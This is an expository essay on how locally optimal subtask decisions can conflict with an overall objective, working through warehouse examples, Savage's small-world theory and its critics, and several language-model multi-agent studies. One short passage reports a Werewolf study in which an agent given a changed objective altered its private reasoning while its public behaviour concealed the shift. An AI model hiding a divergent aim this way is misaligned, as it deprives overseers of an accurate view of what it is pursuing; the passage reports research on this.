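# When locally optimal subtask choices conflict with an agent's overall objective

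## How a good choice on a part can be a bad choice for the whole

People and organisations usually split a large task into parts and decide each part separately. A company leaves packaging to one department and transport to another, and a language model writing a long program may hand pieces of it to other copies of itself. Each part is usually judged by its own standard. This works well when the parts have little effect on one another, but otherwise the option that scores best on one part can make the overall result worse, even though everyone has done well by the standard they were given. Management writers call this sub-optimisation, and decision theorists, economists and AI researchers have each encountered versions of it.

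### Decisions, objectives and coupling

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the decision maker can do, states are the facts outside her control that affect how things turn out, and outcomes are what she ends up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone about to go for a long walk, who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella she stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she ends up either wet (worth 0) or dry with her hands free (worth 10). These numbers are utilities, and the expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

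EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she takes the umbrella.

Unlike the walker, who has one decision to make, most agents make many decisions that affect a single aim. The overall objective is what the agent, or a team acting as one agent, is trying to achieve across all its decisions. A subtask is a part of the whole task that someone decides or carries out separately, and the local objective is the measure they use to judge choices within it.

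In an invented example, a warehouse aims to deliver parcels at the lowest total cost. The packing department chooses the box, and its manager is responsible only for packaging costs. A compact box costs 10, and a bulkier one made of thinner board costs 7. The carrier charges by volume, so the bulkier box costs more to ship.

| Box | Packaging | Transport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 10 | 20 | 30 |
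| Bulky | 7 | 25 | 32 |

The bulky box is the better choice under the local objective because it saves 3 on packaging, but it adds 5 to transport, which makes it worse by 2 under the overall objective.

Now suppose the carrier charged by weight and both boxes cost 20 to ship. The totals would be 30 for the compact box and 27 for the bulky one, so the bulky box would be the right choice. The best box therefore depends on the carrier's tariff, which the packing department doesn't set or see. This dependence of the best choice in one subtask on what is chosen or happens in another is called coupling. One remedy is a correction, an addition to the local objective that accounts for effects on the other parts. If the warehouse bills the packing department 5 for every bulky box while the volume tariff lasts, a bulky box costs the department 12 and a compact one costs 10, so the manager picks the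 compact box without needing to know anything about shipping.

The parts of a system can be coupled strongly or weakly. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) called systems nearly decomposable when their parts interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out after several hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. One can therefore study each room by itself over a few hours, and over the longer run one needs only one temperature reading from each of the other rooms. Simon was writing more about physical and social systems than about choices, but links this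 weak are easy to miss in either, because a short test would barely detect them.

### Where the conflict comes from

In the warehouse, the packing manager's problem leaves out an effect on another part. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports a case among language-model agents, in which a planner, an executor and a verifier shared an allowance of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for the runs it used, and no single run was a mistake, yet the team used about three times its allowance because no agent was responsible for the shared limit. Teams exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four out of five when the agents could see the running total. When Heng had the surrounding software count the runs and block the 21st, the teams stayed within the limit. The software guaranteed that last result, and five trials are too few to show whether seeing the total helped. The more useful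 finding is that average progress on the task did not fall when the software enforced the limit, which suggests that the extra runs had contributed little.

A local problem can also include the right effects but give them the wrong value or probability. Suppose the carrier charges by weight, so the choice of box doesn't affect transport costs, and the packing department pays 100 for every parcel that breaks. The choice then affects no other department. The manager assumes that either box fails once in a hundred times. If the bulky box's thin board actually fails five times in a hundred, that box adds 4 to the expected cost of breakages, and a saving of 3 becomes a loss of 1.

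Wrong values can do similar damage, even when the local measure ranks every outcome correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by changing the walker's numbers. Staying dry with the umbrella is now worth 4, getting wet 2, and staying dry with free hands 8. The ranking is unchanged, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. If the original numbers reflect what matters overall, someone who judges the subtask by the new ones will rank the outcomes correctly and still choose the wrong act. The right choice also depends on how much better each outcome is, and a measure checked only for its ordering may get that wrong.

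The remaining source of conflict is commitment. In January the carrier charges by weight. The warehouse adopts the bulky box, saves 3 on every parcel, and schedules its next packaging review for December. In March the carrier switches to charging by volume, and every parcel then costs 2 more than it needs to until someone reconsiders the box. The January decision was correct given the facts at the time, but the warehouse stayed committed to it after those facts changed. Warehouses still have reason to make such commitments, since reconsidering the boxes every morning would cost as much as it saved.

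A remedy for one source of conflict does not fix another. Charging the packing department for transport does not correct a bad estimate of breakages, and a better estimate helps little if the department will not look at it until December.

### Problems that resemble this one

A large task can also go badly because somebody misstated its overall objective. The warehouse's owner might care most about parcels arriving on time but tell everyone to keep costs down. The departments could then coordinate perfectly, find the cheapest combination of box and carrier, and deliver late. Better coordination would not help the owner, and it might make things worse because the departments would pursue the wrong aim more efficiently.

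The problem is different when the people involved want different things. The economist Roy Radner (2018) defines a team as decision makers with common interests and beliefs, who control different decisions and may act on different information. He places team theory between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and game theory. A packing manager who knows how the bulky box affects transport costs, but orders it anyway for her bonus, is no longer part of a team in Radner's sense. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict among language-model agents playing Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and accusations. They changed one player's objective but not its assigned role. The group's results suffered, and the player's private reasoning shifted to suit its new aim, but its public behaviour showed little of this change. Correcting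 the local objective would not address such a conflict, because the player was pursuing something else.

It can be hard to tell whether people have different aims or are measuring progress towards the same aim differently. In a lecture on his early research, Simon (1978) recalled a field study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly in the 1930s. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the purpose of the recreation programme and did not appear to be competing for territory, but they quarrelled over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook economic solution was to shift money until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. Simon concluded that they could not do this because nobody could measure what a dollar did in either. The public works head saw a playground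 as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation head saw it as a place where children played together with adult guidance. Each judged spending by a nearer goal that he could connect with his own actions, a habit Simon calls subgoal identification. Simon also allows that self-interest and the wish for power can shape which nearer goal a person adopts. His view that the two men shared an underlying aim is an interpretation, and a less charitable observer might have concluded that their interests conflicted.

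Plain error is easier to distinguish. A packer who pays 8 for a box on sale at 7 has failed by her own measure. Such errors add up quickly in long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) notes that a system with a 1% chance of error at each step will fail on average after about 100 steps. The study's system, MAKER, completed more than a million steps without a mistake on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. It split the task into the smallest possible subtasks, took a vote among several answers to each, and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. Once the system has settled on a correct sequence of moves, it only has to get each move right, so removing errors is enough to solve the puzzle. The same method would not help the warehouse, because packing managers working from the same cost sheet would vote for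 the bulky box every time.

*MASPO* (2026), a procedure for improving the instructions given to each agent in a team of language-model agents, distinguishes an agent's success in its own role from its contribution to the team. It scores a new instruction on whether the agent's output better meets the requirements of its role, whether the next agents do better with that output, and whether the team's final answer improves. It uses the label "Local-Global Misalignment" for cases in which an agent meets its local objective but fails to support the system. Someone who looked only at final answers could not tell these cases from ones in which an agent did its own task badly.

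### Why agents divide tasks at all

Dividing a task can cause trouble, but deciding everything together can take far more work. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need to try about half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can work on one dial at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 trials. The reduction is this large because the dials are not coupled at all, so the correct setting of one is the same wherever the others are set. Few real tasks divide this cleanly, but even a small fraction of that reduction can justify some loss in the quality of the result.

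Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, turned this bargain into a formula. They consider someone who needs to get from work to a post office by an unfamiliar route, and who might first head for a café she knows well. In their model, the value of making the café an intermediate goal is

R = expected value of (−number of steps − planning time)

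so a somewhat longer walk can be the better choice if it is much easier to work out. The researchers tested the idea on 806 people and 30 small networks of locations. People's choices of intermediate goals fitted this account better than they fitted rival theories of how one ought to divide a task. They fitted a simple rule of thumb better still, which is to choose places that lie on many shortest routes. The authors show that their account can justify this rule, though the result leaves open how much weighing of costs people actually do. Dividing can also backfire. For a searcher who wanders at random, an intermediate goal halfway along lengthened the search in their simulation, because such a searcher often reaches the destination without ever passing the halfway point.

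For language models the scarce resource is often context, the text that a model has before it when it answers. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The leading models almost always found a stated fact in a text of that length, but on tasks that required tracking a long series of changes, such as following balls under shuffled cups, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. The researchers had told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code, a restriction that many working agents do not face. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the overall scores of 26 models fell by 24.3% on average when the range of tested lengths grew from 128,000 tokens to a million, with drops ranging from 8.5% to 60.5%. Some of the decline occurred because some models cannot take in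 a million tokens, and the testers cut the middle out of any input that did not fit.

Giving every agent information about the whole task therefore takes a lot of resources, and in Heng's trials the agents that could see the shared count mostly overspent anyway. The alternative is to divide the task carefully. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which one agent assigns subtasks to several workers, whose results depend on one another through shared variables and common interfaces. On this analysis, the assigning agent should look for a division that lets each worker score highly on its own part and also keeps the coupling between parts small. These two aims can conflict. For example, merging packing and transport into one department would remove the coupling between them but give one manager twice as much to think about.

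A decision maker who cannot handle the full problem can also simplify it. Simon distinguishes finding the best solution for a simplified world from finding a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and holds that neither approach is better in general. His example of the first is a factory that must set production and employment while demand fluctuates. The exact problem was often too heavy to compute, so Simon and his co-workers assumed that all costs were quadratic, rising with the square of a deviation. The best rule was then a simple linear one that needed only the average forecast of sales. This rule is optimal in the simplified world but at best good enough in the factory, depending on how closely the assumed costs resemble the real ones. Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded modern Bayesian decision theory,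 put a similar limit on his own work. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside what he called a small world.

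## Savage's small worlds and the condition for a faithful one

The phrase "utterly ridiculous" comes from Savage's discussion of two proverbs in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). He based his theory on "look before you leap" and contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, looking before leaping means listing every policy you could follow for the rest of your life, in full detail, and choosing one now. Nobody can do that, and Savage thought people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He still kept the principle. In his view, someone who crosses bridges one at a time is also looking before leaping, but in a world small enough to make it possible.

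Savage said that he could not state general rules for selecting small worlds that are safe to use, and that the selection might always depend on judgement and experience. In section 5.5 of the book, he answered the more limited question of when the probabilities and values in a small problem agree with those of the full problem it came from.

### From a whole life to a short list of options

The theory starts from an extreme idealisation in which a person makes only one decision, how to live, by choosing a plan that covers all later decisions. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If he breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, he will have to find something else for breakfast. Savage treats "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" as one act, and "break it into the bowl, and take the family to a restaurant if that goes wrong"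 as another. The full problem of choosing how to live is the grand world. Its states include everything relevant, and its consequences are final and contain no uncertainty. Because the person chooses everything at once, there are no separate subtasks whose interactions could be overlooked.

Actual decisions look more like the one facing Savage's character Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Buying either car is a gamble on how much of the rest of his life turns out, although the simplest analysis treats all three options as sure things. The convertible is fragile, and it will be worth buying only if he manages to arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. Either car would be a mistake if illness in the family were about to leave him short of money, and either would be better than cash if prices were about to soar.

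Savage built this double character into his definitions. To make a small world, one groups the states of the grand world and treats each group as a single state. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2^12 = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg can work with two states, "good" and "rotten", each of which covers 2^11 = 2,048 of the original 4,096. The groups form a partition, with every grand-world state in exactly one group, so the grouping ignores distinctions but excludes no states.

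The outcomes of a small world are grand-world acts, such as owning the convertible, which the person treats as if they were settled results. Savage assumes that there are finitely many of them. His main illustration is a lottery, so it is convenient to call them prizes. A small-world act assigns a prize to each small-world state, just as a lottery ticket does. (Current writers also use the term more loosely, as *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) does for the whole domain of classical decision theory.)

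Every small-world act corresponds to one grand-world act. To see what a ticket brings in a given grand-world state, one finds the group to which the state belongs, looks up the prize for that group, and asks what the prize is worth in that state. Savage ranks small-world acts by ranking the grand-world acts that correspond to them, so the preferences in a small world are the person's real preferences. Write E(k) for the average worth of prize k across the whole grand world, and E(k | B) for its average worth across the states in which event B happens. If a ticket pays prize k in event B_k, its expected utility is

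E(ticket) = sum over prizes k of P(B_k) × E(k | B_k)

In the formula, each prize's value is its average worth when the person wins it, which may differ from its average worth overall.

Savage acknowledges that a cash prize is really an opportunity to choose among many purchases, but he simplifies, at least for a first attempt, by replacing the whole set with the best one. A result in the small world can therefore contain a later decision.

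### A ticket for a convertible

Suppose Jones can choose one of two free tickets. The rain ticket wins him a convertible if it rains during his holiday, and the dry ticket wins him one if it stays dry. A losing ticket wins him nothing, which is worth 0 to him in either weather. The convertible is worth 2 to him in the rain and 8 in dry weather. The probability of rain is 0.6, so the car's average worth is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

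Someone who holds the rain ticket gets the convertible only when it rains, so the ticket's value depends on what the car is worth in the rain. Splitting the problem into how likely rain is and what a convertible is worth misses this dependence. The correct answers to those two questions are 0.6 and 4.4, but multiplying them values the car without taking into account that it is raining.

| Ticket | Chance of winning × average worth of the car | Chance of winning × worth of the car when won |
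|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 × 4.4 = 2.64 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Dry | 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |

The orderly method picks the rain ticket, which is worse by 2. Jones's mistake is to multiply two numbers, which is valid only if the weather has no bearing on what the car is worth. He has no false belief about the weather or the car, unlike the warehouse manager, who was wrong about how often the fragile boxes failed.

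This is a case of coupling, and one can write down the correction. The orderly method values the rain ticket 1.44 too high and the dry ticket 1.44 too low. For a ticket that pays prize k in event B and nothing otherwise, the amount to add is

P(B) × (E(k | B) − E(k))

which statisticians call the covariance between the event and the worth of the prize. It is 0.6 × (2 − 4.4) = −1.44 for the rain ticket and 0.4 × (8 − 4.4) = +1.44 for the dry one. The correction is zero when the prize is worth as much on average in the event that pays it as it is overall.

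### Which postulates survive the reduction

Savage's theory derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. He lists seven postulates about a person's preferences among acts and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. He then supposes that the postulates hold in the grand world and asks which of them must also hold in a small world constructed from it.

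| Postulate | What it requires | In a small world |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The person ranks all acts in one consistent order | Holds automatically |
| P2 | Her preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ | Holds automatically |
| P3 | Learning that an event has happened does not change her order of preference among outcomes | May fail |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | May fail if there are more than two prizes |
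| P5 | She strictly prefers at least one outcome to another | May fail |
| P6 | She can divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one piece reverses no strict preference | May fail |
| P7 | If she likes every outcome of one act at least as much as a second act, she likes the first act at least as much, and likewise with "at most" | Holds automatically with finitely many prizes |

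P1 and P2 hold in the small world because small-world acts are grand-world acts under another description, and Jones already ranks grand-world acts consistently. P5 fails only if all the prizes are equally good, in which case there is nothing to decide. The other three postulates need more attention.

Savage's discussion of P3 starts with someone who is going on a picnic with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. In invented numbers, the suit is worth 10 near water and 0 inland, the racket is worth 2 near water and 6 inland, and the chance that the picnic will be near water is 0.7. The suit is the better choice because its average value is 7 and the racket's is 3.2, but anyone who learned that the picnic was inland would prefer the racket. This appears to violate P3. Savage replies that owning a suit or a racket is an act, not a consequence. The consequences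 are things like a refreshing swim, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while one's friends are in the water, and he sees no reason why learning the location would change the person's preferences among those.

That reply protects P3 in the grand world, but it can't be used in a small world, where the prizes are acts by definition. A small world with the suit and the racket as prizes and the possible picnic sites as states violates P3. The same prizes satisfy P3 if the states are the possible results of an unrelated raffle, because no result changes the preference for the suit.

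P4 can fail even when P3 holds. Suppose we add to Jones's lottery a sedan worth 9 in any weather. He now prefers the sedan to the convertible and the convertible to nothing, whether it rains or not, as P3 requires. If the prize is the sedan, he would rather bet on rain, which is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4, than on dry weather, which is worth 3.6. If the prize is the convertible, he would rather bet on dry weather. The first choice suggests he thinks rain is likelier and the second suggests he thinks dry weather is, so no single set of probabilities can describe all his choices among these tickets. Without the sedan, the only two prizes are the convertible and nothing, and P4 cannot fail. The convertible is still worth more in dry weather, but his bets no longer reveal this through an inconsistency.

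P6 fails in Jones's problem simply because the problem has only two states. The postulate requires states that one can cut into very small pieces, and Gaifman and Liu (2017) note in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that satisfying it takes infinitely many events. Savage's usual device is a coin that the person can toss as many times as necessary. A spinner works just as well here. Its pointer can stop anywhere on a dial, and where it stops is independent of the weather and of everything else that affects the car's worth. Each state now consists of a kind of weather and a pointer position, and one can make the arcs on the dial as narrow as one likes.

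With the spinner added, and with the convertible and nothing as the only prizes, Jones's small world satisfies all seven postulates. Savage calls such a small world a pseudo-microcosm, and he found it encouraging that similar additions could turn almost any small world into one without great difficulty. He reserved the name microcosm for a pseudo-microcosm in which every event has the same probability as in the grand world and the utility of every prize is its average worth there.

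### The probabilities that fit the choices

A person whose preferences satisfy the postulates behaves as if she had a definite set of probabilities. In a pseudo-microcosm, one can use Savage's derivation to work out these probabilities.

Take two prizes g and h, where h is better on average, and consider a bet that pays h if B happens and g if it does not. Its expected utility is

E(bet) = P(B) × E(h | B) + P(not B) × E(g | not B)

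Adding and subtracting P(B) × E(g | B) collects all the terms in g into its overall average:

E(bet) = E(g) + P(B) × E(h − g | B)

Now define a new quantity for each event:

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

The expected utility of the bet becomes

E(bet) = E(g) + E(h − g) × Q(B)

Only Q(B) changes from one bet on these prizes to another, so the best bet is the one on the event with the highest Q. Q also obeys the rules of probability. It is never negative, because by P3 the better prize remains at least as good whatever event occurs. If two events cannot both happen, the Q of one or the other happening is the sum of their separate Qs, and an event that is certain has a Q of 1. The person therefore bets as if Q were her probability.

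For the convertible and nothing, the formula gives

Q(rain) = 0.6 × 2 / 4.4 ≈ 0.27

Q(dry) = 0.4 × 8 / 4.4 ≈ 0.73

Multiplying these by the car's average worth of 4.4 gives the tickets' true values, 1.2 and 3.2, and correctly ranks the dry ticket higher.

One might worry that Q depends on which two prizes one puts into the formula. In the lottery that included the sedan it does, since the sedan and nothing give Q(rain) = 0.6 while the convertible and nothing give 0.27. That small world violated P4, however. When the postulates hold, they allow only one set of probabilities to agree with the person's bets, so every pair of prizes that differ in average worth must yield the same Q. It follows that

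P(B) × E(f − f′ | B) = Q(B) × E(f − f′)

for any prizes f and f′ and any event B.

Savage used this equation to find the utilities. Take a ticket that pays each prize k in its own event B_k, and measure every prize from the baseline g:

E(ticket) = E(g) + sum of P(B_k) × E(k − g | B_k)

= E(g) + sum of Q(B_k) × E(k − g)

= sum of Q(B_k) × E(k)

The last step works because the Qs add up to 1. It shows that the average worth of a prize always serves as its utility in a pseudo-microcosm, which Savage thought somewhat surprising. In Jones's calculation, 4.4 is therefore a valid utility for the car, even though the car is not worth 4.4 in any weather. Jones's mistake was using it with 0.6 instead of 0.27.

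The true value of the rain ticket is 1.2, which is 0.6 × 2 or, before rounding, 0.27 × 4.4. The first product accounts for the bad weather in the value of the car, and the second accounts for it in the probability. The orderly calculation, 0.6 × 4.4, accounts for it in neither.

A pseudo-microcosm does not by itself lead anyone to choose badly. If Jones compares the tickets by thinking about what each would bring him, he prefers the dry one, as he would in the grand world, so his preference is equally correct in both. He can go wrong if the small problem is built from the real probabilities of the events and the average values of the outcomes. Organisations are prone to this error because the people who forecast events and the people who value outcomes often work in different offices, and the product of their numbers can be wrong even when each number is right.

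The opposite mistake is to treat Q as a belief. Suppose a third ticket pays Jones the convertible if the pointer stops in an arc covering 3/11 (about 27%) of the dial. The spinner has nothing to do with the weather, so this ticket is worth 3/11 × 4.4 = 1.2, and Jones is indifferent between it and the rain ticket. An observer who knew only his choices would conclude that he thought the chance of rain was 27%, when he thinks it is 60%. The observer could use the 27% figure to predict how Jones would choose among further tickets for the convertible, but should not use it to decide whether to hire a tent for a wedding.

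### When the real probabilities are safe to use

A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm if Q(B) equals P(B) for every event. Comparing the two sides of the general equation shows when this happens:

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′)

for all prizes f and f′ and every event B of positive probability. In words, learning which small-world event has happened must not change how much better, on average, one prize is than another. Jones's problem fails because the convertible beats nothing by 2 in the rain, by 8 in dry weather and by 4.4 on average.

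The condition is about differences between prizes, so an event can affect all of them equally without violating it. If rain made Jones's holiday worse by 3 whichever prize he won, the condition could still hold, even though the weather would matter to him a good deal.

If the prizes are not all equally good, the condition implies every postulate except P6. In a small world that already satisfies the postulates, checking one pair of prizes with different average worths is enough to establish the condition.

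A small world that fails the condition may still lead to the right choice. Suppose the convertible is worth 4 in the rain and 5 in dry weather, which again averages 4.4. The rain ticket is truly worth 2.4 and the dry ticket 2.0. The orderly method values them at 2.64 and 1.76, so it correctly picks the rain ticket. Now suppose Jones can also choose a spinner ticket that pays the convertible on 57% of the dial, which is worth about 2.51. The orderly method still picks the rain ticket, which is now the wrong choice. The same small world can therefore lead to the right choice from one set of options and the wrong choice from another. The closer the options are in value, the less the prize's value has to depend on the weather to cause a mistake.

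Savage illustrated the failure with a more abstract case. Let the grand world be a square, and let its true state be a point chosen at random from it, with coordinates x and y between 0 and 1. The small world records only x, so each of its states is a vertical line through the square. The prizes are zero and a finite number of multiples of one positive function h(x, y). Because every prize is a multiple of the same function, the prizes keep the same order on every line, and the small world satisfies all seven postulates. Its probabilities come from the density

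q(x) = (average of h along the vertical line at x) / (average of h over the whole square)

Integrating q over a set of lines gives Q for that set. The real probabilities have a density of 1 everywhere, so Q matches P only if h has the same average along every line. If h(x, y) = 2x, for example, its average over the square is 1, so q(x) = 2x. The left half of the square then has a Q of only 1/4, although its real probability is 1/2.

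Savage observes that q will not typically equal 1 for every x. Mathematically, then, a pseudo-microcosm is ordinarily not a microcosm, so anyone who relies on the condition needs a reason to think it holds.

His example of a lottery drum supplies such a reason. Someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, and the numbers decide who gets which prize. The numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so a thousand dollars or a car is worth the same to him whichever number comes up. Savage allows for an exception if the person, or someone he has some contact with, holds other tickets. If Jones's brother wins a fortune whenever number 7 comes up, a thousand dollars may be worth less to Jones when 7 is drawn than when another number is.

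More exactly, the draw is statistically independent of the grand-world acts that serve as prizes, so E(f | B) = E(f) for each prize f, and the condition follows. Jones's spinner is a drum in this sense, but the weather is not, because it determines both who gets the convertible and how useful a convertible is.

### Savage's own doubts

Savage saw one way to check the condition without examining the whole grand world. A prize that is worth the same in every grand-world state satisfies E(f | B) = E(f). In a pseudo-microcosm, one pair of such prizes with different worths is therefore enough to establish the condition. The postulates concern the person's preferences, which she can examine without detailed knowledge of the grand world.

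Jones's sedan shows how the check would work. The sedan was worth 9 in any weather, and winning nothing was worth 0 in any weather. With the sedan among the prizes, Jones wanted to bet on rain to win one car and on dry weather to win the other, which violated P4 and revealed the hidden dependence.

It is hard to find a prize whose worth is really fixed. The sedan's worth was fixed only by stipulation. Money's worth varies, as Savage's own account of Jones shows, since inflation or illness would change what a thousand dollars could do for him. Very specific consequences come closer to having a fixed worth, but one often cannot deliver them in every state. Gaifman and Liu point out that the theory needs acts that yield the same consequence in every state, and that this would require John, the cook in their version of Savage's example, to make a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a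 rotten one. A car is easy to hand over in any weather, but partly because "a car" leaves open much of what determines its worth.

Savage conceded that the idea of a consequence with a fixed worth takes the grand world quite seriously, and he credited a conversation with Francesco Brambilla for making him face this. He called the condition unsatisfactory because he could see no way to verify it without taking the grand world much too seriously. He felt that the chance of being misled by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, but he thought the lack of a usable test was "to say the least, ground for caution".

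He presents the remark about remoteness as a feeling and gives no argument for it. It is easy to share where a drum, a coin or a randomised experiment determines the events, because somebody has arranged for those events to be irrelevant to everything else. It is much harder to share for weather, prices or the progress of a neighbouring project, which often affect both who gets an outcome and how much it is worth. (The statistician Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, later stressed that people construct their small worlds.)

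The issue came up again near the end of Savage's life, when Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, objected to the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage answered that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of such difficulties. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes another remark from the correspondence, that the consequences Savage had described to Aumann were "not ultimate". Savage added that an ultimate analysis might seem desirable, but that it probably did not exist and would certainly risk being cumbersome.

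## Whether anyone can know that the small problem is faithful

Savage requires that learning which small-world event has happened not change how much better, on average, one prize is than another. To be sure that this condition holds, Jones would have to know how rain affects everything that makes a car worth having. He made the small problem to avoid that work, and Savage saw no way around the difficulty.

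### Whether there is a grand world to match

The condition assumes that Jones already has preferences about his whole life, which the small problem either reproduces or distorts. Shafer doubts this. On his account, people construct their probabilities and preferences as they deliberate, along with the small world in which they do it. The values Jones constructs in a finer problem therefore may not average to the value he constructed in a coarser one. He might value a convertible at 6 but, when asked about rain and dry weather separately, say 2 and 8, which average 4.4 at his probabilities. On this view, Jones has no finished set of preferences that would show whether 6 or 4.4 is right.

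Shafer concludes that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy between a person's problem and that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and that a different kind of argument is sometimes more convincing. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews his alternative, which uses goals in place of utilities.

Shafer also relies on experiments in which people violate Savage's postulates. A defender of Savage can reply that a rule for choosing well may be sound even if people often break it, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. This is a good reply to someone who points to violations of a single postulate, but it is weaker against the claim that people had no settled preferences to begin with, because the postulates are about how such preferences fit together.

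Even so, Shafer's proposal needs something like Savage's condition. In a game of chance, the draw decides who gets a prize but doesn't affect what the prize is worth. A ticket that pays a convertible when it rains is a poor match for such a game because the rain also affects what the convertible is worth, which is why the ticket fails Savage's condition too. The advantage of Shafer's approach is that Jones needs only a good reason to accept or reject the analogy, and he can often find one without describing the rest of his life.

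Modica goes further and treats small decisions as the proper object of study, with no larger decision that they have to reproduce. His decision maker is unaware of some distinctions but suspects that she has missed something. She therefore does not equate an outcome with an act that appears to produce it in every state. Let v(x) be the value of the outcome itself and u(x) the value of the act that appears to guarantee it, and let n be an outcome for which the two are equal. Then

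u(x) − u(n) = t(x) × (v(x) − v(n))

where t(x) lies between 0 and 1 and measures her trust in her own model. If n is worth 5 and her trust is 0.8, an act that promises an outcome worth 8 is worth 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4, and one that promises an outcome worth 2 is worth 2.6. She expects good prospects to turn out a little worse than they look and bad ones a little better. This is a sensible way to express general doubt, but it doesn't tell her which of her options has the hidden problem. An act that promises more still ranks above one that promises less.

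The philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), keeps the grand world as the standard but doesn't require anyone to describe it. In his view, a person choosing in a small world should treat her preferences there as her best estimates of what she would prefer if she considered everything relevant. Joyce works within causal decision theory, in which the probabilities of an option's outcomes reflect what the option causes and not merely what choosing it indicates (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). In his formula for expected utility, a coarse outcome's value is the average value of the finer outcomes it contains. If "a convertible in the rain" is worth 3 in light rain and 1 in heavy rain, and the two are equally likely, then it is worth 2, and Jones calculates the same expected utility whether or not he separates light rain from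 heavy.

This clarifies what a small-world value is supposed to estimate, and it rules out Jones's original mistake of using 4.4 for a car he would win only in the rain. But an honest estimate of the right quantity can still be badly wrong. If Jones has never considered that the convertible's roof leaks, he will overvalue the car in the rain, and the formula will then give too high a value for the ticket.

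### How much one has to foresee

Binmore argues that this difficulty limits Savage's theory to cases where a person can consider every possible course of events before she chooses. He argues that Savage's postulates require only that her choices be consistent with one another, which does not guarantee that her beliefs are accurate. Consistency is valuable because of the work it takes to achieve. The person imagines every course that events might take, asks what she would believe after each, and revises her judgements until they fit together. Savage did this on a small scale when he changed his answers to a set of choices between gambles after the economist Maurice Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent. In a large world nobody can finish the process, because nobody can list every future discovery.

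Binmore therefore uses "small world" to mean a problem that someone can examine completely, which is narrower than Savage's formal definition. Jones's problem has only two states, but he has not examined everything that could affect the value of a car.

Binmore also proposes what to do after a surprise. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others, and Alice has only ever distinguished red from not red, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. She now learns that the others are black or white in an unknown proportion, and that white matters. The only event inside "white" that she could already measure is the impossible one, so white has a lower probability of 0. The smallest event she could measure that contains white is "not red", so white's upper probability is 2/3. Binmore would have her assess a bet using a weighted average of the two. If she puts three-quarters of the weight on the lower figure,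 white and black each count for 1/6. The three colours then add up to only 2/3, so these are no longer ordinary probabilities.

A person usually can't tell whether she is inside Binmore's limit, because a complete list of possibilities and an incomplete one look the same to whoever wrote them. Binmore accepts that people seldom know the correct set of states even in small worlds. Games are the clearest exception because their rules specify what can happen, but a packing manager has to choose a box without such rules. Bradley (2015) draws a similar boundary in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*. He thinks the standard theory is essentially right for people who are aware of every relevant option and possibility and can judge them precisely, and he treats the boundary as a reason to develop principles for everyone else.

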